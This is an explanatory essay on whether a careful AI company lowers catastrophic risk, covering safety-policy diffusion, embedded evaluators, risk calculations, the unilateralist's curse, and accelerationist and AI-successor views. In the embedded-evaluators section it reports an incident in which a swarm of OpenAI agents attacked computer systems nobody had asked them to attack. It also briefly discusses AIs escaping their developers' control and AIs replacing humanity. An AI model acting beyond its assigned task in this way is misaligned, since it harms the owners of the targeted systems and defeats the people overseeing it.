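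Still, the companies had other reasons to write safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the summit, and Meta published one about nine months after it. Anthropic may have made the promise easier to obtain by showing that a working company could have such a policy. It is hard to say how many of the others would have written one without Anthropic's example or the summit.

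The copies also varied in substance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve policies in December 2025. All twelve described protections for released models, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and only eight gave conditions for halting development. The twelve did not include policies from Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai, four of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades. This is a problem for the race to the top, which depends on influencing the least careful companies, because they may care least about Anthropic's example.

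A second possible case involves classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic turned on stronger classifiers against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, and it says some other companies have since added similar ones. But those companies' models were becoming more dangerous at about the same time. OpenAI had already described some of its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, so it had its own reason to act.

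The clearest case of a rival responding to Anthropic came in 2026, over embedded evaluators. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and on September 12 Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By September 18, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) was also citing posts by Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

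OpenAI's narrower version came in November, when the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR and three other organizations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the pledge but welcomed it because the partners were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to do it.

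Altman's pledge is good evidence that one company's public commitment can draw a matching one from a rival. The evidence about what OpenAI then did is more mixed. OpenAI said the pilot fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, didn't mention Altman's pledge. The whole industry was also reacting to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. That incident gave OpenAI good reason to invite outsiders in, whatever Anthropic did.

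Better evidence would come from inside the rival companies, such as an OpenAI memo about losing candidates to Anthropic over a particular practice. Without such evidence, it seems fair to conclude that Anthropic's example has led to earlier adoption of some safety practices, especially at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nobody has measured how much risk this removed.

Companies can also follow one another in weakening their safety commitments. When Anthropic loosened some of its commitments in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that others would use this as an excuse to weaken theirs. They did welcome Anthropic's new promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if those were more effective and cost about the same. Under that promise, a rival can also lead Anthropic to strengthen its protections.

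### A worked calculation

A small calculation helps to show what the argument depends on. Suppose one company will build advanced AI first, and suppose the other companies are all equally careless. Then let:

- **q** be the chance that the careful company is first
- **r** be the risk of catastrophe if a rival is first
- **c** be the risk if the careful company is first
- **s** be the average risk removed because rivals copy its practices
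- **d** be the risk added because its presence speeds up the field and leaves less time for safety work

If the careful company stays out, the risk is r. If it joins, the risk is qc + (1 − q)r − s + d. Joining therefore reduces the risk when:

**q(r − c) + s > d**

Say a careful company has a one-in-four chance of being first, and the risk is 20% if a rival is first and 10% if the careful company is. Its chance of winning then lowers the risk by 0.25 × 10, or 2.5 percentage points. If the lost time adds 3 points and nobody copies the company, joining raises the risk by half a point overall. If rivals do copy it and that removes 1 point, joining lowers the risk by half a point, even with the lost time.

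These numbers are only illustrations, but changing a few of them shows how fragile the result is. In the table, s, d and the last column are in percentage points.

| Case | q | r | c | s | d | Effect of joining on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody copies the company | 0.25 | 20% | 10% | 0 | 3 | 0.5 higher |
| Rivals copy some practices | 0.25 | 20% | 10% | 1 | 3 | 0.5 lower |
| The company is less careful than it thinks | 0.25 | 20% | 16% | 1 | 3 | 1.0 higher |
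| Rivals become less careful in response | 0.25 | 20% | 10% | −1 | 3 | 1.5 higher |
| The company leads, doubling q, s and d | 0.50 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 6 | 1.0 lower |

The last row is relevant to the tension that Amodei described. If leading doubles a company's chance of winning, its influence and the time it makes everyone lose, it doubles the company's existing effect, whether helpful or harmful. Leading improves the trade-off only if influence and the chance of winning grow faster than the lost time.

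The calculation favors the careful company in at least two ways. One is that it assumes the company wins only by displacing a careless rival, but a new entrant may also take staff, money and customers from another careful company. If half of the entrant's chance of being first came from an equally careful rival, the 2.5 points would fall to 1.25.

It also assumes that the first company to build dangerous AI determines whether there is a disaster. If several companies build it within a few months of one another, one careful winner can't stop the others from causing a disaster, and q(r − c) may be very small. A careful company would then have to justify joining the race mainly by its influence on the others, so the evidence about copying would matter more than who wins. Amodei seems to expect this situation, since he writes of a sizable number of actors able to build powerful AI.

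Because the formula has five unknowns, a founder who wants to join the race can choose numbers that support joining. But the formula still rules out some bad arguments. Showing that a rival is reckless, or even that the new company would be safer, isn't enough. The founder also has to say how likely the company is to win or change its rivals, and how much time everyone would lose.

### Who gets to count as the careful one?

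Every founder can make the argument at the same time, but they can't all be running the most careful company. Altman made it about Google, and Musk later made it about Google and OpenAI. Suppose four founders each believe the numbers in the second row of the table, but all four companies are as risky as the rivals they fear and no company copies another. Each founder expects to lower the risk by half a point but actually raises it by about 3 points.

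People also tend to judge their own character generously. Constantine Sedikides and colleagues found in 2014 that even prisoners in England rated themselves more trustworthy than the average member of the public. Founders have further reasons to think well of themselves, because they choose colleagues who share their views and would find it painful to conclude that their company shouldn't exist.

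The best reply is that some companies are safer than others, and outsiders can check part of this by comparing published tests, safety spending and what happens when a model misbehaves. They can then rank companies at least roughly, but they can't tell how large r − c is, because no company has built a superintelligence and nobody can count how often each one's methods fail.

Believing that one is more careful can itself make a company less cautious. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. A player who thinks its own system is more likely to be safe gets an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the savior premium:

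**savior premium = D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)**

D is the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe. Suppose deploying costs 10 units, and a player believes its system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it thinks the rival's system also has an 80% chance, the premium is zero and it deploys once a safe system would be worth 12.5. If it puts the rival's chance at 70% and D is 50, the premium is 5 and the threshold falls to 6.25. If the rival's chance is still 70% but D is 100, the player deploys even when a safe system is worth nothing to it.

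In Tan's model, the more a player fears the disaster, the sooner it will deploy a system that might cause it. Going first does reduce the danger if the rival really is about to deploy a more dangerous system. But both players can reason this way, and then both give up time they could have spent making their systems safer.

Tan assumes that the winner takes everything and that a player who waits lets its rival decide. Real companies can share a market and can sometimes talk to each other. Amodei also denies that Anthropic's strategy is to get there first. Still, Tan's result is a reason to be wary of anyone whose case for hurrying gets stronger as the danger grows.

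### The unilateralist's curse

Too many people can act even when their judgment is unbiased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take the same action alone, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether it would do good. If the action is harmful, most may correctly decide against it, but one who is too optimistic can still go ahead. The chance that somebody acts rises with the number of people who could.

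In their model, each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead rises to about 50% with four people and 79% with nine. This happens even though none of them is selfish and their estimates are too low as often as too high.

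Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example close to the AI case. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which helped start the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

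One remedy is for each person to ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, since that is when one person's decision matters. In the paper's example, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, two people should each act only if they estimate the action's value to be at least 0.54, and four people should each require an estimate of about 1. Another remedy is to vote and accept the result. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause certain genetic experiments until they could settle on safety rules together.

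It isn't obvious who should vote on whether to build AI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act can leave out people who could have become able but thought the project was a bad idea. This applies to AI, since someone who decided in 2015 that nobody should build AGI probably didn't start an AGI company, and a poll of company founders would miss that person.

The first of two good replies to using this argument against AI companies is that mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that the unilateralist's curse could still be real if people in the past were too deferential for other reasons.

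The other reply is more specific to AI companies. The model assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it, but people who argue "better us than them" believe the value depends on who acts. The curse also applies less well once somebody has already acted. It fits the people who first decided to build AGI fairly well, since their refusal might have delayed it, but a founder in 2021 faced a race that was already under way.

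But each later entrant also decides alone whether to add another competitor, and the most optimistic people are still the most likely to go ahead. Founders also read the same papers and talk to the same people, so their errors probably aren't independent. That reduces the effect of adding more founders, but it means they could all be wrong together. The curse is a good reason for a founder to demand more evidence than feels necessary, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic shouldn't exist.

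### Did safety research speed up AI products?

Anyone who claims that a careful company won't speed up the field too much has to account for its research as well as its products. Much of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

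Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of training from human feedback in 2017. They wanted a way to teach AI goals that nobody could write down exactly. In one experiment, people watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, without anyone giving it a formula for one.

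The method proved commercially valuable. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. That November, OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, whose success drew heavy investment into AI. Safety research also gave people a reason to build larger models. In 2019, Amodei told a reporter that his team wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. The team's work on such models helped show how reliably performance improved with size.

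Critics conclude that people worried about AI helped to start the boom they feared. In a 2023 essay, Christiano defended the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), arguing that it was a basic step that later alignment research needed. He also argued that holding it back would have created an overhang, in which models kept getting stronger while people underestimated them, until somebody found a way to use those abilities all at once. The critics can answer that a later surprise would still have left more time to prepare, provided that researchers used it well.

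Both sides have a point, and nobody can test what would have happened in 2022 without RLHF. OpenAI had also improved GPT-3 with a simpler method, training it on good answers that people had written, so a popular chatbot would probably have arrived before long. A delay of months seems more likely than one of many years, but that is a guess. The researchers of 2017 could hardly have predicted ChatGPT, so they are easier to excuse than someone who publishes a method today knowing that it will make products more attractive.

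Not all safety work is like RLHF. A classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons doesn't make a model better at writing code, and it may annoy customers. Companies can also choose to delay a release. Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 and held it back, partly because it didn't want to speed up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The delay was a sacrifice for Anthropic, but it gave the world very little extra time because a rival was nearly ready.

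The harm a company does by speeding up AI also depends on when it does so. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, since today's models give researchers so much to study. If he is right, Anthropic's early effect on the pace of AI may have done little harm, while the same effect in 2026 could do a lot. But Amodei spent those early years building AI, so this conclusion suits him. His argument also leaves out other uses of the time, since governments could have spent an extra year writing laws regardless of what the models of 2023 could do.

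By Amodei's reasoning, someone starting a frontier company today would need a better case than he had in 2021, because several companies already say they are the careful one and speeding up the field now uses up time that he considers valuable. Anthropic's decision about whether to stay in the race is different. Closing the company wouldn't recover lost time, and its researchers and chips might go to less careful rivals. That is a reasonable case for staying even if joining was a mistake, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should keep trying to lead.

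## What do accelerationists believe?

Amodei treats a faster AI race as a cost that a careful company has to justify. Accelerationists count it as a benefit. They think people should speed up technological progress, here in AI, and stop trying to hold it back. They agree on that more than they agree on why. Some start from thermodynamics and others from free markets, and a few hope that machines will eventually take over from humanity. (Some neo-Nazis also use the word, for the separate idea of hastening society's collapse.)

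### From Nick Land to Marc Andreessen

Later accelerationists borrowed much from the British philosopher Nick Land, who was the main influence in an unofficial research group at Warwick University in the 1990s. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* describes the group as just a piece of paper on a door.

*A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (Land, 2017) explains accelerationism by contrasting two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback. It turns the heat down when a room gets too warm, so the temperature stays roughly the same. Land thinks capitalism runs on positive feedback. Trade pays for industry, industry makes more things to trade, and each round makes the next one bigger. He wrote that mankind is capitalism's "temporary host, not its master", and he sees no purpose in the process beyond more growth.

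Land also thinks the process now moves faster than institutions can make decisions, so by the time people agree to control it, it will be too late. He is predicting this more than recommending it, and he doesn't claim that the outcome will be good for anyone. In 2013 two writers on the left, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, proposed keeping the speed of technological change but getting rid of capitalism. Land dismissed the idea because he counts anything that reliably feeds the acceleration as capital. This makes his conclusion true by definition, so it doesn't settle whether a socialist economy could innovate quickly.

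Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as a more cheerful version of accelerationism. Its main founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and posted on Twitter as "Beff Jezos". Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that he announced the movement in May 2022, in a post he has admitted was partly a joke. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money and people into AI safety. Verdon recalled in a 2023 conversation (*Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, diyhpl.us) that the founders had bonded over making fun of effective altruists and AI safety.

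That July, Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, published the movement's main theoretical text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which set out what they called a physics-first view. They credited Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but they celebrated its growth because they thought it would carry civilization and consciousness to the stars.

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), brought a version of these ideas to a much larger audience. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which a16z posted on October 16, 2023, he defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", in a passage that the Genetic Literacy Project quotes. He names Land as one of his "patron saints" and, according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen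 Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, links to two of e/acc's anonymous leaders.

In the manifesto, Andreessen argues mostly from economics and history, with little physics, that markets and technology have made people richer and will keep doing so if nobody interferes. He lists existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle among the ideas he considers enemies. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, read it as a political tract, which seems right for an essay that opposes a range of regulations.

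These writers differ most over where human beings fit in. Land sees people as carriers of something that will outgrow them. Verdon and bayeslord have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate"; they don't mind whether intelligence exists in bodies or machines. Andreessen wants more humans. He thinks the population could easily reach 50 billion and that people will settle other planets (Jones, 2023). He wrote, "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us", and in another 2023 essay he argued that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

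### The argument from physics

Verdon and bayeslord's notes are dense, but their argument comes down to roughly four steps:

1. Matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy, which is energy that can do work. Life began this way, and evolution and intelligence continue the process.
2. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people. In a market, resources go to the organisms that are useful to civilization, so capitalism is itself a kind of intelligence.
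3. This larger system adapts better when it contains more variety. Regulators tend to reduce variety, and they can't predict such a complicated system well enough to steer it.
4. People should therefore help the process along and leave it free to find its own way.

The first step draws on work by the physicist Jeremy England and on a result called the Crooks fluctuation theorem. The theorem compares the chance that a small system follows some path with the chance that it follows the same path backwards:

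**chance of the path ÷ chance of its reversal = e^(entropy produced)**

Entropy is, loosely, a measure of disorder. If a change produces 10 units of entropy, it is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reversal. This helps explain why the ash from a burned log never turns back into a log.

Verdon and bayeslord infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures and uses up more energy. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it compares a change with its own reversal and doesn't rank all possible futures by energy use. England's theory does compare different outcomes, but how likely each one is depends on its stability and how easily matter can reach it, as well as on the energy absorbed along the way. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile Torres calls England's theory highly speculative and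 points out that England doesn't apply it to economics.

The third step borrows a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, which in a simplified form is:

**speed at which average fitness rises = variance in fitness**

For example, suppose half of an economy consists of firms growing at 2% a year and half of firms growing at 6%. The average growth rate starts at 4%, but the faster firms become a larger share of the economy, so the average rises by about 0.04 percentage points a year at first. If the two rates were 0% and 8%, the average would still start at 4% but would rise four times as fast, so variety does speed up adaptation in this sense.

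But "fitness" here only means growth. The formula works the same way whether the fastest-growing firms sell medicine or something addictive. It also doesn't imply that government always reduces variety. Breaking up a monopoly, for example, is a top-down intervention that increases the number of competitors.

The more persuasive part of the third step is about knowledge. Verdon and bayeslord argue that officials see only part of what is happening, that reports lose accuracy as they travel up a hierarchy, and that a corrupt person at the top can damage everything below. Economists such as Friedrich Hayek long ago made similar arguments against central planning that did not rely on thermodynamics.

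### From what nature does to what people should do

Even if the physics were right, the fourth step wouldn't follow, because how the universe behaves doesn't determine what people should want. The philosopher David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century. To get from "nature does this" to "people should help", the argument needs another premise, such as "whatever nature favors is good", and hardly anyone believes that. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil.

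The phrase "will of the universe", which the notes put in quotation marks, makes the missing premise easy to overlook. The universe has no will to obey or defy. Regulators and effective altruists are also products of physics and evolution, so physics doesn't make a start-up more natural than a safety agency.

Verdon came closest to answering this objection in a December 2023 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). Fridman asked whether people should be wary of reducing human civilization to an equation. Verdon compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people have to obey whether they believe in it or not, and said that e/acc was trying to point out what is true and chart a path from there. In the forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a hostile critic reports that supporters put it more bluntly, saying that fighting the universe is pointless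 because you will lose.

Gravity is a good comparison, but it supports accelerationism's critics at least as much. Engineers have to account for gravity when they build an aircraft, yet it doesn't determine where they should fly or make falling good. If resistance were hopeless and faster AI inevitable, it also wouldn't need a movement to promote it. E/acc's supporters plainly fear that people can slow it down, and if people can, they need a reason to choose speed. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) also objects to the appeal to inevitability, because it puts a technological imperative above human dignity.

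Verdon also replies that energy use is a better measure of progress than happiness. He thinks people who maximize pleasure could end up scrolling on TikTok forever, and he dislikes measuring progress by GDP because the value of money keeps changing. He told Fridman that energy is objective and hard to game. It is certainly easier to measure, but a civilization could score well by wasting it on a large scale, for example by heating empty stadiums all winter.

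In practice, Verdon seems to care about more than energy. A commenter defending him under Mowshowitz's largely critical post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* pointed to Verdon's statements that a world with less consciousness would be worth less. This is a respectable value, but it doesn't come from thermodynamics. It also means that a great deal depends on whether AIs that replaced us would be conscious. The notes dismiss the worry that unconscious "zombie" AIs might replace us, on the ground that evolution would favor conscious ones, but nobody knows whether that is true.

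A more modest argument avoids Hume's objection. If people want a civilization that grows and survives, and markets adapt better than planners, then people have a reason to prefer markets. Most people could accept the first premise. Whether the second holds for advanced AI depends on how markets, governments and AI work, and the physics is very little help in answering that question.

### What accelerationists can argue without physics

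Accelerationists claim that central control of AI is more dangerous than AI itself. Verdon told Fridman that safety was "the perfect cover for centralization of power". He argued that someone who has made a system 99.9999% safe can always ask for another nine, and that each request can justify more surveillance. He objected to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI because he feared it would lead to government control of openly available models and registration of powerful chips. He thought this would discourage amateur programmers, including some who might have made discoveries in AI safety.

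The fear of central control is reasonable, and OpenAI's founders had the same fear about Google and then about Musk. In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out that rulers have always depended on other people to watch their subjects and fight their wars, and that those people sometimes refuse. AI could do the watching and robots the fighting. OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin worries that similar tools would let a political elite of 500 control a whole country.

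Verdon's argument about the extra nine is too broad, though, because it would apply equally to aviation. Aviation regulators could also demand endless improvements in safety, but in practice they set a standard and allow planes that meet it to fly. Many rules also give no one much power, such as a law that makes a company publish its test results, which falls far short of creating a surveillance state.

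Fear of concentrated power can even be a reason to go slower. Buterin asked his online followers whether they would rather give one group a monopoly on a hypothetical technology too dangerous for everyone to have, or delay it by ten years. They voted overwhelmingly for the delay on three platforms and with three different candidates for the monopoly. His followers don't represent the general public, but they might be expected to like new technology.

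Accelerationists also claim that competition spreads power. Verdon wants AI developers to hold one another in an "adversarial equilibrium", in which each acts in its own interest and none gets strong enough to rule the rest. Torres summarizes the related case for openly available AI as the hope that a thousand good AGIs could stop one bad one. Andreessen goes further and writes that markets "prevent monopolies and cartels" (quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Why Are Our Tech Overlords Who Promise Utopia So Eager to Build*, 2025).

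Andreessen's claim looks too strong, though the record so far supports a weaker version. Competition did stop Google from having AGI to itself, but a frontier company now spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing, so few can keep competing. Power could still be less concentrated than under a single state project, which is probably the comparison accelerationists have in mind.

Whether many good AIs could stop a bad one depends on the kind of attack. A thousand defenders may well be enough against a fraudster, since banks can share information and block the account. They would have a harder time with a new virus, because one release is enough and every country has to be ready for it. Verdon's equilibrium also assumes that the people competing can control their own AIs. If they can't, having more competitors creates more chances for one of those AIs to escape.

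The third claim is that people have usually been too afraid of new technology. Buterin, who agrees with much of this, points to a chart of life expectancy over the last century. Both world wars appear as dips, but they are much smaller than the gains from food, sanitation and medicine. Fear has also done damage, as when predictions in the 1970s that a growing population would exhaust the Earth's resources helped inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilizations in India.

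Andreessen concludes from this history that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom a faster AI could have saved is "a form of murder". Delay may well cause deaths if AI speeds up medicine. But the accusation of murder leaves out any deaths that haste might cause, so it persuades only someone who already agrees that the danger is negligible. Whether delay would cause more deaths than it prevented can partly be calculated, and people who take catastrophe seriously have tried to do so.

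Buterin draws a different lesson from the same history. New technology often fixes problems that earlier technology caused, but he credits people's deliberate action for this, not Andreessen's "techno-capital machine". The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying it. Solar panels became cheap after governments and companies paid for decades of research.

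Buterin also doubts that past technologies are the right comparison for AI, because a telephone or a printing press changes society but can't outthink people. He compares advanced AI with the moment when humans surpassed other apes, which was bad for most of the other apes. People can also fix a technology's problems afterwards only if they survive them. London had time to clean up its air after the Great Smog of 1952, but a mistake with a superintelligence might not leave that time.

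### Defensive acceleration

Buterin calls his own position d/acc. The "d" mainly stands for defense, but also for decentralization, democracy and "differential", which means speeding up some technologies more than others. He wants to favor technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a powerful authority. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and so helped it keep a government with very little central power. He hopes technology can give everyone similar protection.

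- Against pandemics, he would fund air filtering, ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, early detection and vaccines that people can give themselves. He has put money into this through a fund called Balvi, which requires its projects to be open source.
- Against hackers, he wants more secure devices and cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves, such as their citizenship, without revealing who they are.
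- Against false information, he likes Community Notes, Twitter's system for adding corrections to posts. It shows the notes that people with differing politics agree on, instead of the most popular ones.
- Against war and disaster, he wants sturdier infrastructure, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains and not from the first explosions.

Verdon would let the market determine which technologies are useful. Buterin thinks the profit motive alone won't lead people to develop the right ones. His view is plausible for pandemic prevention, because a company that prevents an outbreak has trouble charging the millions of people it protected.

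Buterin's position has two weaknesses. First, as he admits, technologies don't sort neatly into offense and defense. An AI that finds security flaws, for example, helps whoever uses it first. Second, defenses take time to build, so d/acc works only if dangerous AI doesn't arrive much sooner than they do. In *Vitalik's new article*, Buterin (2025) restated the idea as decentralized and democratic defensive acceleration. He also considered an emergency measure that would cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. E/acc supporters would be unlikely to propose this, and his considering it suggests that he doesn't expect defensive technology to be enough in every case.

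### People who welcome AI successors

Some people expect AI to replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence and think this could be good. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children", and Larry Page defended a version of this view in his quarrel with Musk. Its best-known defender now is Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error.

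Sutton has argued in talks and interviews since 2023 that succession from humans to AI is inevitable. In his view, humanity has no common government or agreed plan that could prevent it. He expects that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He adds that people can choose how to feel about this, and could regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them.

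Sutton's first premise is weaker than it looks, because countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol without a common government. Agreement on AI is much harder, since AI is far more profitable than the refrigerator chemicals that the protocol restricted. But even if he is right that succession will happen eventually, it could take ten years or three hundred, and the difference matters a great deal to people alive today. His comparison with children is appealing as long as the successors treat people well. Parents usually accept that their children will outlive them, but not that their children will push them aside or kill them.

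Many accelerationists reject this view. Andreessen expects AI to remain a tool rather than become humanity's successor. Buterin thinks AI might succeed humanity and dreads the prospect. When he asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligent AI that they would like to live in, they most often chose Iain Banks's Culture novels, where people live for centuries in comfort under the care of machines called Minds. Buterin objects that the humans in these books are effectively pets. Verdon, who describes himself as a post-humanist, is closer to Sutton, although he also says he wants humanity to flourish.

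Accelerationists therefore differ on what would count as failure. If an AI took control of the world, Andreessen would have to admit he was wrong about the technology, while someone who hoped for a successor to humanity might consider it a success.

### The TESCREAL critique

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who runs an AI research institute called DAIR, think the quarrel between accelerationists and AI safety advocates hides how much they agree on. They group both sides under the acronym TESCREAL, which covers seven overlapping beliefs and communities:

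- **Transhumanism**: people should use technology to enhance themselves far beyond present human limits
- **Extropianism**: intelligence should expand into space and take new, posthuman forms
- **Singularitarianism**: people will soon create an intelligence greater than their own
- **Cosmism**: much the same as extropianism, with older Russian roots
- **Rationalism**: an online community, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, that studies how to reason better
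- **Effective altruism**: using evidence to do as much good as possible
- **Longtermism**: effects on the distant future are among the most important things in ethics

Torres calls the disagreement between e/acc and longtermism a family dispute because the two ideologies are so similar. Both want civilization to grow as large as possible and spread through space, and both expect to need AGI to do it. They mainly disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone before that happens. Torres and Gebru think both sides neglect people whom AI is harming now, such as badly paid data workers and the victims of biased software. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* explains that Torres and Gebru's paper also traces the drive to build AGI back to the eugenics movement.

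Ozy Brennan's reply, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, concedes much of this. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions most people would find strange, including that human minds aren't special and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares pointing this out to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech. The label is useful for that kind of explanation.

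Brennan objects to treating everyone who holds one of these beliefs as though they held all seven. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and some spend their money on malaria nets. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about it a lot, even without a philosophy about the distant future.

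Torres and Gebru are probably right about the shared assumptions. It is also fair to raise the history, since Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was a leading eugenicist, but that history doesn't show what an effective altruist believes now. The acronym TESCREAL is also nearly useless for predicting what people will do about AI. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and Andreessen compares slowing it to murder, so a lawmaker who treated them as one camp would misjudge both. Andreessen seems to have liked the label. According to Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, he once described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

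Molly White's simpler criticism, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, is that effective altruism and e/acc both use philosophy to disguise self-interest. She asks why these movements so often approve of whatever is making their members rich. Verdon runs Extropic, which is developing computer hardware for AI, and Andreessen invests in AI companies. These financial interests are a good reason to check their arguments carefully, but they don't show that the arguments are wrong, and they don't explain well why anonymous posters with no investments support e/acc.

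### Where the movement stands in 2026

By 2026, some observers said e/acc was mostly dead, because people rarely mentioned it any more on Twitter or popular technology podcasts. It may have faded partly because its supporters got much of what they wanted. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order that Verdon had complained about. The label may also have lost its appeal once almost everyone agreed that AI was important, since that belief no longer set anyone apart.

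The people behind the movement are still active. Andreessen's firm, a16z, reposted a conversation about the manifesto on January 1, 2026, and in April it posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026), a debate between Verdon and Buterin. The podcast notes, published as a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, still presented e/acc and d/acc as the two competing visions. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* describes Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House, a role that gives him more influence over AI policy than a few thousand Twitter profiles had.

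It is hard to say how much of that influence comes from the ideas. Andreessen would probably have opposed AI regulation even if he had never read Land or Verdon, because his firm owns shares in companies that would have to comply with it. A rule that protected those companies from new competitors would be a better test of his beliefs. It would make him money, but he ought to oppose it because his manifesto condemns monopolies and cartels.

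## Is there a case for speed that takes catastrophe seriously?

Unlike Andreessen, some philosophers and economists weigh the deaths that haste might cause against those that delay might cause. They accept that there is a real chance advanced AI ends in disaster, but several still conclude that the world should move fast, or at least shouldn't wait long.

### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that a superintelligence on humanity's side could cure diseases and reverse aging, so people will die while they wait for it. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation. The patient may die on the table, but will die later if they refuse the operation. He rejects the comparison between building AI and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette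 is safe.

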